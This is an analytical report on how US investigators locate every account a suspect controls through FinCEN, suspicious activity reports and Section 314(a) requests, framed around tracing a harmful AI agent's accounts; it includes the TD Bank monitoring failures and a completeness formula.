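# Finding every account a wrongdoer controls: financial intelligence channels and whether they could map a harmful AI agent's accounts

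## What it takes to find every account

Financial intelligence is information about accounts and transactions that governments gather to detect and investigate crime. One use is finding a suspect's money. An investigator usually starts with a name, perhaps with a birth date or an old address, and has to learn which institutions hold accounts for that person. In the United States, thousands of institutions could hold them. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, runs the main federal program for asking banks about named suspects. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 13,887 financial institutions took part that year.

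The United States, unlike European Union countries, has no central register of who holds which bank account. An investigator therefore has to ask the institutions or search the reports they have already sent to the government. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), in which an institution confidentially describes activity it suspects, and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. These reports leave out any account that never gave a bank reason to file one.

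The same problem would arise with a harmful AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as browsers, code and payments. If an agent with access to money did serious damage, the authorities would want to find every account it used, and would have to start with the channels that already exist for human suspects.

Those channels developed over about thirty years. In 1970 Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which requires financial institutions to keep records and report certain activity. FinCEN followed in 1990. In 1995 about a dozen national agencies of the same type formed the Egmont Group, a network for exchanging information across borders. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then made it possible for US investigators to ask thousands of banks about a named suspect at once.

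### Financial intelligence units

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is the national body that receives reports of suspicious activity from institutions such as banks, analyses them and passes the results to investigators. In most countries it is not itself a police force. The American FIU, FinCEN, can fine institutions that break the Bank Secrecy Act, but it cannot run criminal investigations or arrest anyone (Congressional Research Service, *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*, 2026). When FinCEN finds a possible crime, it refers the case to an agency with those powers. It also forwards such agencies' questions to the banks.

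Much of the searching happens outside FinCEN. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN gave 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies direct access to its search tool for BSA reports, and their staff ran 2.52 million queries. Certain federal agencies with their own connection to the data ran another 61 million. FinCEN's analysts wrote about 540 reports for law enforcement and other customers over the same period. Most investigators, then, query the FIU's database themselves and only occasionally have its analysts work on their case.

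Other countries divide the work differently. Of the 139 units that answered a survey for the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025*, 102 were administrative bodies, 18 belonged to law enforcement, 2 were judicial, and 17 mixed these types. Only 22 conducted criminal investigations or prosecutions. A question about one suspect's accounts may therefore go to a detective in one country and to a civil servant with no investigative powers in another.

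### What a bank records about its customers

A search of bank records can only find what the banks wrote down. For US banks the minimum is a matter of federal regulation, and the text stands in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the eCFR being the government's online edition of its regulations. Before opening an account, a bank must in general obtain four things:

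- a name
- a date of birth, if the customer is an individual
- an address, which for a company means a principal place of business or other physical location
- an identification number

For a US person, the number is a taxpayer identification number. A foreigner may instead give a passport number, or the number of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph.

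The bank must then verify the customer's identity, which it may do within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can check a driver's license or passport, or compare the customer's details with those at a consumer reporting agency or in a public database. The law requires a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows who the customer is, which is well short of certainty. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

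An agent, in the legal sense of a representative, may also open an account for someone else. The bank must then treat the person being represented as its customer and identify them, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. This is the manual for US bank examiners from the FFIEC, the council through which federal banking regulators coordinate their examinations. The rule would suit AI agents reasonably well, since software has no birth date or tax number and some person or company has to stand behind the account. But it only works if the bank knows that the account is being opened for someone else.

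These few fields also limit what an investigator can ask. A query sent to nearly 14,000 institutions has to use data that all of them hold in roughly the same form. FinCEN's fact sheet on the federal search program (2025) describes requests that contain the subject's name, addresses and as much other identifying data as possible. Many banks also store phone numbers, email addresses and details of the devices customers log in from, but the identification rule does not require them to. An investigator who has only a device number or a crypto wallet address cannot count on every bank being able to look it up.

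Some standard identifiers are also more useful than others. Thousands of people can share a name, and one person's name can be spelled several ways. A tax number belongs to one person but helps only an investigator who already knows it.

#### Companies and their owners

A company's account is held under the company's name and tax number, so a search for a person finds it only if the bank's records link that person to the company and the search covers that link. Investigators need to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. A 2016 Treasury rule requires banks to identify beneficial owners when a company becomes a customer. Banks used to do this again each time the company opened another account, but FinCEN relaxed the requirement in a February 2026 order, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Banks must now identify the owners only when the company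 opens its first account with them, when they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it.

FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026 to write this relief into the rule. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), welcomes the first change on the ground that collecting the same information repeatedly has little value. That is fair as long as the information is the same, but if a company changes hands and the bank has no reason to ask, someone searching its records may find only the previous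 owner.

In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, Congress ordered FinCEN to build a national database of companies' beneficial owners, which seemed likely to give investigators another place to check. The act defines beneficial owners in part as people who own at least 25 percent of a company or exercise substantial control over it. FinCEN expected 32.6 million existing companies to report, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report their foreign owners.

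The Treasury maintains that the change does not compromise national security. But its own earlier risk assessment, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, found that the lack of timely access to good ownership data "has continued to hamper law enforcement investigations." For finding accounts, the earlier assessment is more convincing, because a central database would have let an investigator look up a person's companies by name and then ask banks about each one. Banks also lost a tool they had hoped to use in their own checks on customers, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*. A bank's own file is now one of the few places that records both a US company's owner and its account.

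### Locating, reading and freezing an account

A bank that finds the suspect in its records reports a positive match, meaning that it holds, or recently held, an account or transaction of the suspect. The investigator has then located an account but may not yet look inside it. FinCEN describes the results of its program as lead information, which investigators can use to decide where to look but not in place of a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. To get the account statements, the investigating agency must meet the legal standard for the tool it chooses.

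The distinction protects people whom a bank has matched by mistake, or whom the police suspect on thin grounds. It also means that an investigator following a large network has to alternate between locating accounts and obtaining their records. A match identifies the bank, and the statements then show where the money came from and where it went, which helps the investigator identify the next accounts to ask about. Each round requires new legal process.

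Freezing an account requires another power, beyond those needed to find it and read its history. Many FIUs can stop money from leaving temporarily. Of the 139 in the Egmont Group survey, 97 can suspend or postpone a transaction and 58 can freeze funds or other assets. Only 18 can seize assets, or take them into state custody. Prosecutors and courts generally handle forfeiture, the permanent loss of ownership. For example, attorneys at the US Department of Justice bring the cases when the money belongs to corrupt foreign leaders, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Asset Recovery Tools & Procedures* (2020).

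The order in which investigators use these powers matters because freezing an account alerts its owner to the investigation. If they freeze the first account they find, they may lose the rest. If they wait until they have found every account, the first may be empty.

### Time to answer

Search channels can be compared on two measures. The first is time to answer, which runs from the decision to search until investigators learn which institutions hold accounts.

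The time a search takes includes the steps before any bank hears of the case. An officer has to write the request, a superior has to approve it, and the FIU has to check it and send it out. Banks in the federal program then have two weeks to reply. The search ends when the matches arrive, before anyone has obtained a statement or frozen any money. Replies arrive at different times, and a channel that delivers half its matches on the second day is more useful than one that delivers all of them on the fourteenth, even if both finish on the same day.

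How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the target moves money. Two weeks may do no harm if the suspect keeps savings in one place for years, but money that passes through an account in an afternoon will be gone before the answer arrives.

### Completeness

The second measure is completeness, the share of all the accounts a subject controls that a search finds. An account can escape a search in several ways, and it helps to separate them by writing completeness as a product:

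**completeness = reach × identifier share × match rate**

Reach is the share of the subject's accounts that are held at institutions the search covers. A search of US banks does not cover foreign banks or self-hosted crypto wallets, whose keys the user holds directly. The identifier share is the proportion of reachable accounts that carry the identifier used in the search, such as the subject's name. The match rate is the proportion of those accounts that the banks' matching catches despite misspellings, old addresses and clerical errors. Each share is measured only among the accounts that passed the previous step, so the product of the three is exactly the share of accounts the search finds, even if the three are not independent.

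Suppose a network controls 2,000 accounts, and 90 percent of them, or 1,800, are at institutions the search reaches. If 30 percent of those are in the suspect's name, 540 remain. If the banks catch 95 percent of those, the search finds 513.

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.2565, or about 26 percent

The figures are illustrative and describe no real case, but the same arithmetic applies to real cases. Completeness can never be higher than the smallest of the three factors. With the other two factors unchanged, perfect matching software would raise the result from 26 to 27 percent, and searching every institution in the world would raise it to 28.5 percent. Doubling the identifier share would double the result to 51 percent. A suspect who uses accounts in other people's names lowers the identifier share.

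For the same reason, a second search may add very little. In the example, 1,260 of the reachable accounts do not have the suspect's name on them, so asking the same banks about the same name through a different channel will miss all of them again. It helps more to search for a new identifier, such as an address or company name from the statements of an account already found.

The formula leaves out false matches, which are accounts of unrelated people who share the suspect's name. False matches do not lower completeness, but they take up investigators' time.

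The total number of accounts is the hardest part of the measure to obtain. In fiscal 2025 banks sent FinCEN 64,259 positive responses about 6,883 subjects, or a little over nine per subject, but nobody outside the suspects' own circle knows how many accounts there were to find. The best estimates come from court cases in which prosecutors have reconstructed a network account by account, though prosecutors can list only the accounts they found. If they missed some, the total is too low and the calculated completeness is too high.

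## Suspicious activity reports: what banks have already noticed

An investigator's quickest option is to search the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that financial institutions have already sent to FinCEN. No bank has to do anything, and because SARs are confidential, the search does not alert the suspect. But it only finds activity that an institution noticed, considered suspicious and reported.

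### From an alert to a filed report

A SAR usually starts with software or with an employee. Banks program their monitoring software with scenarios, which are rules describing patterns worth checking, and a transaction that fits one produces an alert. Branch staff can also refer an odd transaction to the bank's compliance team. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the rest of the process. Staff review the alert, decide whether the activity is suspicious, complete and file the report, and keep monitoring the customer.

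A bank must file if a transaction, or several together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that:

- the money comes from illegal activity,
- the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for that customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The test for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) concerns transactions rather than people, so a wanted man can keep an account for years without appearing in a SAR if he uses it only for rent and groceries.

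The bank generally has to file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that could justify one. If it had not identified a suspect on the day it detected them, it may take another 30 days to do so, but it must file by day 60. FinCEN and four banking regulators restated these limits in their joint *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025).

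The filing deadline runs from the day the bank detects the suspicious activity. If money moves on 1 March and the bank detects the problem on 20 March, the report can arrive as late as 19 April, or 19 May if the bank has no suspect, so an investigator who searches on 1 April may find no report of it.

Follow-up reports can take longer still. Under a schedule that FinCEN suggests but does not require, a bank that files its first report on day 30 covers the next 90 days in a second report, due on day 150. A payment on day 31 could take 119 days to reach the database. Under the 2025 guidance, banks also do not have to document a decision not to file a SAR, or run a separate review after filing one to check whether the suspicious activity has continued. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) described the guidance as a response to longtime industry requests.

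In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a wider overhaul of the rules on how banks run their anti-money laundering programs. The SAR deadlines are in a separate regulation. As the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), the proposal would give banks more freedom to decide where to spend their compliance budgets. If a bank had set up a proper program but maintained it badly, regulators could act only on "significant or systemic" failures. Banks might use that freedom to concentrate on serious threats, or to monitor less.

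### What an investigator can search

Once a bank files a SAR, the report goes into a database that FinCEN runs. The report names the subjects the bank has identified, gives the account numbers involved, and includes a narrative in which the bank explains what happened. GAO lists other details that investigators may find in BSA reports, such as alternate names and addresses, a subject's employer, and Internet Protocol (IP) addresses, which identify internet connections.

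The IP address is especially useful because an investigator can search for it in reports already on file, whereas not every bank could look one up on request. If the same address appears in two reports under different names, one person may control both accounts, although strangers can also share a connection.

Investigators can upload lists of names, identification numbers and addresses to FinCEN's search tool. According to FinCEN, authorized users ran 63.9 million searches of BSA data in fiscal 2025, most of them through federal agencies' own systems. Institutions added 4.8 million SARs to the database that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022.

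Investigators can also learn of new reports without repeating a search. When GAO studied the system, the FBI compared the database with its open cases every month and emailed any matches to the agents in charge. Users of FinCEN's tool could set alerts for new reports on a subject. This helps when a suspect keeps opening accounts, though a bank still has to become suspicious of each new account first.

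Not every police force has this access. GAO found that about 85 percent of federal law enforcement agencies could search the database directly in 2018, compared with 54 percent of state agencies and fewer than 1 percent of local ones. The others could ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search on their behalf, but GAO estimated that only 4 to 8 percent of more than 15,000 state and local police departments did so that year. Some did not know the reports existed or how to use them.

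Investigators who can search SARs can also get some bank records faster. A bank must give a law enforcement agency the documents supporting a SAR on request, without a subpoena. Investigators who have no SAR may need surveillance or informants just to learn which bank a suspect uses before they can begin rounds of subpoenas. An official at one agency told GAO that this can take weeks to months. The supporting documents may not cover everything in the account, so investigators who have a SAR may still need a subpoena.

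#### Key terms

Searching the narratives for a type of crime works less well, because banks describe the same thing in different words. Officials at two of the six federal agencies that GAO interviewed raised this problem. To address it, FinCEN publishes alerts that describe a scheme and ask banks to include an exact phrase in any related report. FinCEN (2023) did this for "pig butchering," a scam in which criminals win victims' trust and then persuade them to put money into fake investments. It asked banks to write "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING" both in the narrative and in a field for notes to FinCEN. Daniels (2024) explained in written testimony to the House of Representatives that such terms help FinCEN and law enforcement find and review reports on one topic.

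FinCEN has since issued key terms for financially motivated sextortion (American Banker, *FinCEN warns of surge in financially motivated sextortion*, 2025) and for crimes involving cryptocurrency kiosks (American Banker, *Fincen, seeing scams, urges banks beware crypto ATMs*, 2025). FinCEN (2026) analyzed 33,904 reports of suspected investment scams, filed between September 2023 and December 2025 and describing about $12.7 billion in transactions. According to the ABA Banking Journal, more than half came from money services businesses, which include money transmitters, and about 41 percent came from banks and other depository institutions. FinCEN did not say in its announcement whether analysts found the reports by their key term.

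Searching reports for a key term can bring together accounts whose holders have no known connection, which searching for a name cannot do. This works only if bank staff have read the alert that introduced the term and recognized the scheme. FinCEN could create a term for accounts that banks suspect an AI agent of using, but the hard part would be telling bank staff what such an account looks like. In November 2024, it published an alert on a related subject, criminals' use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) against financial institutions.

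### How many suspects appear in the reports

Figures from FinCEN give a rough idea of how often a search finds anything. In cases opened by the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent of the main subjects had at least one BSA filing. Of the cases with a filing, 79.7 percent involved SARs, which is about 71 percent of all cases opened. The FBI's figures are lower and vary considerably by type of crime.

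| FBI program, fiscal 2025 | Subjects in SARs | SARs | Active investigations linked to SARs or cash reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Organized crime drug enforcement | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
| Transnational organized crime and foreign terrorist organizations | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |

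The 88.6 percent figure is the share of tax cases with a filing, so it doesn't measure how many of a suspect's accounts a search would find. If ten suspects had ten accounts each and banks had reported one account for each of nine suspects, 90 percent of the cases would have a filing, but a search would find only 9 of the 100 accounts.

If a suspect appears in no report, the search finds none of that suspect's accounts, so average completeness across a group of cases cannot exceed the share of cases with a report. That limit is about 15 percent for the FBI's international terrorism investigations. It would be somewhat higher if the FBI counted only reports filed during the year, but FinCEN's table is unclear on whether it did.

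The two agencies' figures also differ because they count different filings. The IRS figure includes every kind of BSA filing, even the forms on which taxpayers declare their own foreign accounts, while the FBI figure covers only SARs and cash reports. A cash report doesn't imply suspicion, since the size of the transaction alone triggers it. Tax investigations also always involve money, whereas a terrorism suspect may have little and spend it on ordinary things. Tax investigators may also be more willing to open a case when they already have financial records.

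According to FinCEN, only 11.7 percent of the investigations that the IRS division opened in fiscal 2025 originated from a BSA filing, even though there was usually a filing on the main subject. Someone trying to map a known suspect's accounts is in much the same position, so it matters little to them whether anyone read the report when it arrived.

### TD Bank

Banks can report suspicious activity only in the transactions they monitor. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money laundering program and to fail to file accurate cash reports. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024.

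Many of the missing transactions were ordinary, including most checks and nearly all domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries wages, government benefits and automatic bill payments between US banks. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank had known about the ACH gap since at least 2012, when employees proposed a scenario to monitor these payments and a senior manager rejected it. The bank later put off other changes to its monitoring while it upgraded the software and then prepared to replace it.

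The replacement showed how much the old system had missed. In the summer of 2023 an outside consultant warned the bank that the new software would produce far more alerts, partly because it would cover more transactions. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations comparing the two systems. The bank did not tell its regulators, and FinCEN found that the bank began to address the gaps only after a regulator learned of the problem. In its announcement of the plea, which the IRS republished as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the Justice Department also said that the bank had not voluntarily disclosed its wrongdoing.

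TD Bank's problems went beyond monitoring. Da Ying Sze ran a network that moved more than $400 million through the bank, largely in cash deposited into accounts held by shell companies and associates. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to coordinating a money laundering conspiracy. Branch employees knew Sze, who gave them gift cards. Several referred the activity to the compliance team, which at one point told them to stop referring the same people for six months.

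The bank eventually filed SARs, many of them late, on more than $300 million of the network's transactions, or over 70 percent of the total. But only six SARs listed Sze as a subject, and they covered less than 10 percent of the illicit activity he conducted at the bank. FinCEN noted when it announced its penalty that his name was also missing from more than 500 cash reports totaling over $400 million. An investigator who searched for Sze as a subject would therefore have found only a small part of what the bank had reported. These shares measure money, not accounts, but they show how low the identifier share can be even when most of the activity is in the database.

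TD Bank sometimes filed reports only after the authorities had shown an interest. It first reported a group of supposed precious metals companies in April 2022, more than a year after the suspicious activity began and after it had received several subpoenas. In a separate fraud, in which more than $300 million passed through the bank, it started filing after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021. For years, its reports on that fraud covered only about 1 percent of the suspicious activity. Investigators who searched the database before making their own inquiries would have learned little or nothing about these customers from the bank.

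TD Bank was also slow to handle the alerts that its software did produce. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and it left thousands uninvestigated for almost a year. FinCEN identified over 6,000 SARs, covering more than $500 million, that the bank filed late during its backlogs. The bank has since agreed to have an independent consultant review its old transactions so that it can file the SARs it missed. A search that found nothing in 2021 might therefore produce results if repeated now.

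It is hard to know how many other banks have gaps like this. GAO found that examiners cited BSA violations at about 23 percent of the banks they supervised each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, but that few of those violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall program. TD Bank is probably an extreme case. Still, its ACH gap persisted through more than a decade of regular examinations, so a clean examination is weak evidence that a bank monitors everything it should.

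### Whether the reports are useful

Banks have long complained that they file huge numbers of suspicious activity reports (SARs) and seldom hear that anyone has followed them up. GAO noted in 2009 that banks were concerned about the cost of SARs and how much the authorities used them. A post on Money Laundering News, a law firm's blog, describes the same doubts among banks working without "meaningful feedback from law enforcement."

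Complying with the Bank Secrecy Act costs small banks more in proportion to their size. For its 2020 report, GAO collected cost data from 11 banks and credit unions. It chose them to vary in size and other respects, but 11 is too few to represent the industry. Their direct costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest institutions and under 1 percent at each of the three largest. On average, 28 percent of the cost came from reporting suspicious and other activity.

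Officials have responded that the reports get plenty of use. FinCEN's director said in December 2019 that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60 percent of all SARs, and FBI officials told GAO that their software searches every BSA report. Neither claim really addresses the complaint, because reviewing a report or searching it with software involves much less than investigating it.

GAO's own survey is better evidence. Between November 2019 and March 2020, it sent questions to 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57 percent replied. GAO estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations had used BSA reports in them from 2015 through 2018. At least 74 percent of users said they had no other source for the same information or only a less efficient one. Among those who used the reports in investigations, 92 percent at least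 occasionally found relevant ones with additional information about a subject. "At least occasionally" is a broad category, and the survey relied on self-reports. But so many investigators probably wouldn't keep using a database that didn't help them.

A bank cannot learn from any of this what happened to its own reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use such reports, so FinCEN cannot give banks comprehensive feedback. FinCEN's surveys of its users do not provide this information either. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates of 2 to 10 percent, with no correction for the possibility that satisfied users were more likely to answer. In the fiscal 2025 survey, which about 1,400 people completed, 91 percent said the data had revealed information they did not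 know, but FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the value of the results.

The FBI figures offer a rough check on the banks' complaint. The five programs in the table above account for about 20,100 SARs, or roughly 0.4 percent of the 4.8 million that institutions filed that year. The share that helps investigations must be higher, since the table leaves out the IRS, the Secret Service, local police and the FBI's other work. Even so, the banks are probably right that most of their reports lead to no result they would recognize.

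That does not make the investigators wrong, because they start with a suspect and look for a report. They can often find a useful one even if most of the database never helps anybody. A SAR that sat unread for three years may be the only record connecting a new suspect to a particular bank, and nobody could have known it would be valuable when the bank filed it.

This makes it risky to cut back on reports only because nobody has used them. The Treasury wants to "de-prioritize low-value activity," as Under Secretary John Hurley said when FinCEN (2025) announced the October guidance. That is reasonable if banks spend the time they save on better monitoring, and a smaller database would also produce fewer false matches. The case for cutting is stronger for cash reports, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anyone. GAO has concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused cash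 reports without making the reports less useful to law enforcement.

FinCEN has estimated that banks would have filed 21 percent fewer SARs in 2018 if the $5,000 threshold had been doubled. The number of accounts in the database would not necessarily have fallen by as much, because banks often report the same account several times.

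## Section 314(a): asking US banks about a named suspect

Investigators can use Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act to find an account that no bank has reported. Every two weeks FinCEN gives participating institutions a list of suspects to look for in their records. FinCEN concluded in *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions* (2025), a filing to the White House budget office, that no government or commercial database could supply the same information.

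The program began in November 2002 with ten requests, sent by email and fax, and banks had seven business days to respond. According to *Status of the USA PATRIOT Act Section 314(a)/Information Requests*, a notice on BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, each request gave investigators something useful, but the banks raised questions about the process. FinCEN suspended the program, consulted its users and restarted it in February 2003.

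### Who can ask, and about whom

Any federal, state or local agency with the power to investigate crimes can ask FinCEN to put a name on the list. Foreign agencies can ask too if their countries give American investigators similar access, which in practice means agencies in the European Union. FinCEN can also make requests for itself or for other parts of the Treasury.

Under 31 CFR 1010.520, part of the eCFR's *Special Information Sharing Procedures To Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity*, the agency must certify in writing that each subject is engaged in terrorist activity or money laundering, or that it reasonably suspects this "based on credible evidence." It must also name a contact person and supply enough identifiers, such as a birth date, address and Social Security number, for a bank to tell the subject from people with similar names. A subject can be an individual, an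 entity or an organization, so investigators pursuing an AI agent would probably have to name the person or company behind it.

Money laundering includes dealing in the proceeds of many other crimes, such as fraud, drug trafficking and smuggling, so investigations of those crimes can also meet the test. But police could not use the program to look for a murder suspect's accounts without evidence of money laundering or terrorism. Of the 1,065 requests FinCEN counted in fiscal 2025, 1,007 concerned money laundering and 58 concerned terrorism.

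For a money laundering request, the agency must also certify that the case is significant and that traditional methods have failed to find the information. Agencies judge significance by factors such as the amount of money, whether a criminal organization is involved and whether the case crosses borders. Because investigators have to try other methods first, they may spend weeks on a case before they can use Section 314(a).

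FinCEN, rather than a judge, reviews the requests, and it seems to turn down very few. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FinCEN’s 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN’s Attention* (2017), an audit based mostly on fieldwork from 2012 and 2013, found that FinCEN accepted 711 of the 745 requests it received from law enforcement in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. FinCEN rejected the other 34 after the agencies failed to answer its questions.

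When FinCEN invited comments on the program in 2025, one person objected that the government should need a warrant. The usual answer is that investigators still need legal process to see any records. That is a safeguard, but being on the list can itself do harm. FinCEN sends the name to nearly 14,000 institutions, and it does not correct the list if investigators drop the case or the subject is innocent, according to the FFIEC manual for bank examiners.

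### From a request to a match

FinCEN normally holds an approved request until the next regular posting, when it uploads the new list to a secure website and notifies a designated contact at each institution. The contact downloads the list, and the institution compares the names with its records, often using software or an outside vendor. The institution has 14 days from the posting date to report any matches. FinCEN instructs institutions not to reply if they find none.

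Investigators can wait up to 28 days for answers after FinCEN approves a request, with up to 14 days before the next posting and 14 days for the banks to reply. For example, if FinCEN posts a list on 1 March and approves another request the next day, that request goes out on 15 March and the banks have until 29 March to answer, 27 days after the approval. A request approved halfway between two postings takes up to three weeks. A central register like those in European countries avoids most of this delay because investigators do not have to wait for each bank to search.

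FinCEN used to hold all the replies until the two weeks were over, but since May 2016 it has emailed new matches to the requesting agency every night. This lets the agency start preparing a subpoena for the first bank while others are still searching. Representatives of six federal agencies told the Treasury Office of Inspector General that replies almost always came within the two weeks, and one had expected them to take a lot longer.

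FinCEN can also send emergency requests between the regular postings, as the FFIEC manual notes. The two-week cycle is FinCEN's practice, and the regulation only requires banks to search "expeditiously" and report within the time FinCEN specifies. FinCEN's public log of postings, *Law Enforcement Information Sharing with the Financial Industry*, appears to include an emergency request. In early 2011 FinCEN posted its lists every second Tuesday, but it posted a single request with 76 subjects on Monday, 21 February, a federal holiday, and the regular list the next day.

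It is less clear how quickly the banks could answer an emergency request. A large bank with automated searches might answer within hours, but one credit union told FinCEN in 2025 that its staff may need one to two days to review an ordinary request. Another commenter wanted FinCEN to send lists no more than once a month, which would save banks some work but raise the longest wait for an ordinary request from four weeks to more than six.

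A match does not freeze the account, and it does not by itself require the bank to close the account or file a SAR. The bank may use the list to decide whether to accept or keep a customer and to comply with other Bank Secrecy Act rules, though FinCEN advises against turning someone away only because they are on it. The bank may not reveal the request to the subject or to anyone else outside a short list of officials. But a subject whose bank suddenly closes an account may guess the reason and start moving money out of other accounts.

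### Which accounts the search covers

Unless a request specifies otherwise, a bank must look for any account the subject has now or had during the previous 12 months. Accounts include loans, brokerage accounts and safe-deposit boxes as well as ordinary deposits. The bank must also check the previous six months for transfers the subject sent or received, and for certain transactions that did not go through an account, such as buying a money order.

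Banks do not have to look for the subject's name among the payments in other customers' accounts. BankersOnline notes that FinCEN's guidance exempts checks processed through an account. For transfers, a bank checks the sender's name only if it sent the money for that person, and the recipient's name only if it received the money for that person. If a subject wires money to an associate, the subject's bank should report a match, but the associate's bank does not have to. Investigators would then learn of the associate only from the subject's account records.

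A bank also searches only once for each request, so it does not have to tell FinCEN if the subject opens an account the day after the search. Agencies can ask again, but each new request means another wait. Even a complete search would soon be out of date for a subject who opens accounts often.

Most institutions that could receive the list never see it. The law allows FinCEN to send requests to any "financial institution," a term that covers many businesses besides banks, including casinos, pawnbrokers and money transmitters. In 2025 FinCEN estimated that 575,873 institutions could receive requests but expected only 12,726, or about 2 percent, to take part. In fiscal 2025, 13,887 took part.

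The missing 98 percent matters less for finding bank accounts than it sounds, because a large bank holds millions of accounts and a pawnbroker holds few. The figures do not show how many payment apps or crypto exchanges receive the list, and that number matters more for a subject who avoids banks. Foreign banks are outside the program, and a US bank is not allowed to pass the list even to its own foreign branches unless the request permits it.

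The number of participants has also fallen, from more than 22,000 in early 2013. Bank mergers probably explain part of the decline. That part doesn't reduce the search's reach, because a bank's accounts are still searched after another participant buys it.

### What a positive response means

Requests in fiscal 2025 named about 6.5 subjects on average, but their size can vary widely. FinCEN's log for 11 January to 22 February 2011 lists 40 requests with 529 subjects in total. Half of the requests had four subjects or fewer, and the largest had 96. An agency can therefore ask about a network of dozens of people and companies in a single request, provided it can certify that it suspects each one.

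In fiscal 2025, every participating institution had to search for all 6,883 subjects, which amounted to about 96 million searches. These searches produced 64,259 positive responses, or about 9.3 per subject and one per 1,500 searches.

The number of these responses can differ from the number of accounts, because an employee reports a match by ticking a box next to the subject's name on FinCEN's website. A bank may therefore send a single response for a subject who has five accounts there, who closed an account eleven months ago, or who once sent a wire transfer from a branch. Some responses are false matches. Investigators may also already know about an account when a bank reports it, especially if they have searched the SAR database first.

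According to early FinCEN figures, institutions reported 21,517 positive matches between February 2003 and August 2005, while the agencies that sent feedback reported 1,777 new accounts and 3,076 new transactions. That is about one new account for every twelve matches. The true number of new accounts was probably higher, since some agencies sent no feedback.

The regulation requires a bank to report the account number for each account it finds, or the date and type of a transaction, along with the identifying details the customer gave. FinCEN waived this requirement in 2003 to reduce the burden on banks. As a result, investigators may not know whether a match refers to an account or to a single transaction. One official told the Treasury Office of Inspector General that an agency may subpoena account records, learn that the match was a transaction, and then have to prepare another subpoena.

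Agencies also wanted to know whether an account was still open and which identifier had produced the match. The matching identifier can be a lead, because a customer with the subject's name but a different Social Security number could be a stranger or the subject under a changed identity. FinCEN responded to the audit by promising to tell banks that they can choose to add such details in a comment field.

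FinCEN argued that collecting everything would slow replies, and that investigators could subpoena the details anyway. But two federal bank regulators told the auditors that providing the information would not burden the banks they supervised, and the current volume supports them. The average institution sends fewer than five positive responses a year. If adding the account details took ten minutes per response, the whole industry would spend about 10,700 hours a year on it, compared with the 555,702 hours a year that FinCEN estimates the program already takes.

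Agencies are using the program more than they used to. FinCEN processed 1,854 requests in the program's first ten years, up to February 2013. The total had reached 8,219 by the end of September 2025 and 9,403 by 15 September 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Agencies therefore made 1,184 requests in those 50 weeks, more than in all of fiscal 2025. Of the 9,091 requests processed by 23 June 2026, 940 concerned terrorism, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026).

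### Feedback from investigators

FinCEN asks agencies to report what came of their requests, and for some years it published the averages.

| Average from agencies' feedback | Published in 2013 | Published in 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| New accounts per request | 8.2 | 10 |
| New transactions per request | 16.2 | 47 |
| Follow-ups with financial institutions per request | 7.3 | 10 |
| Requests that contributed to arrests or indictments | 74% | 95% |

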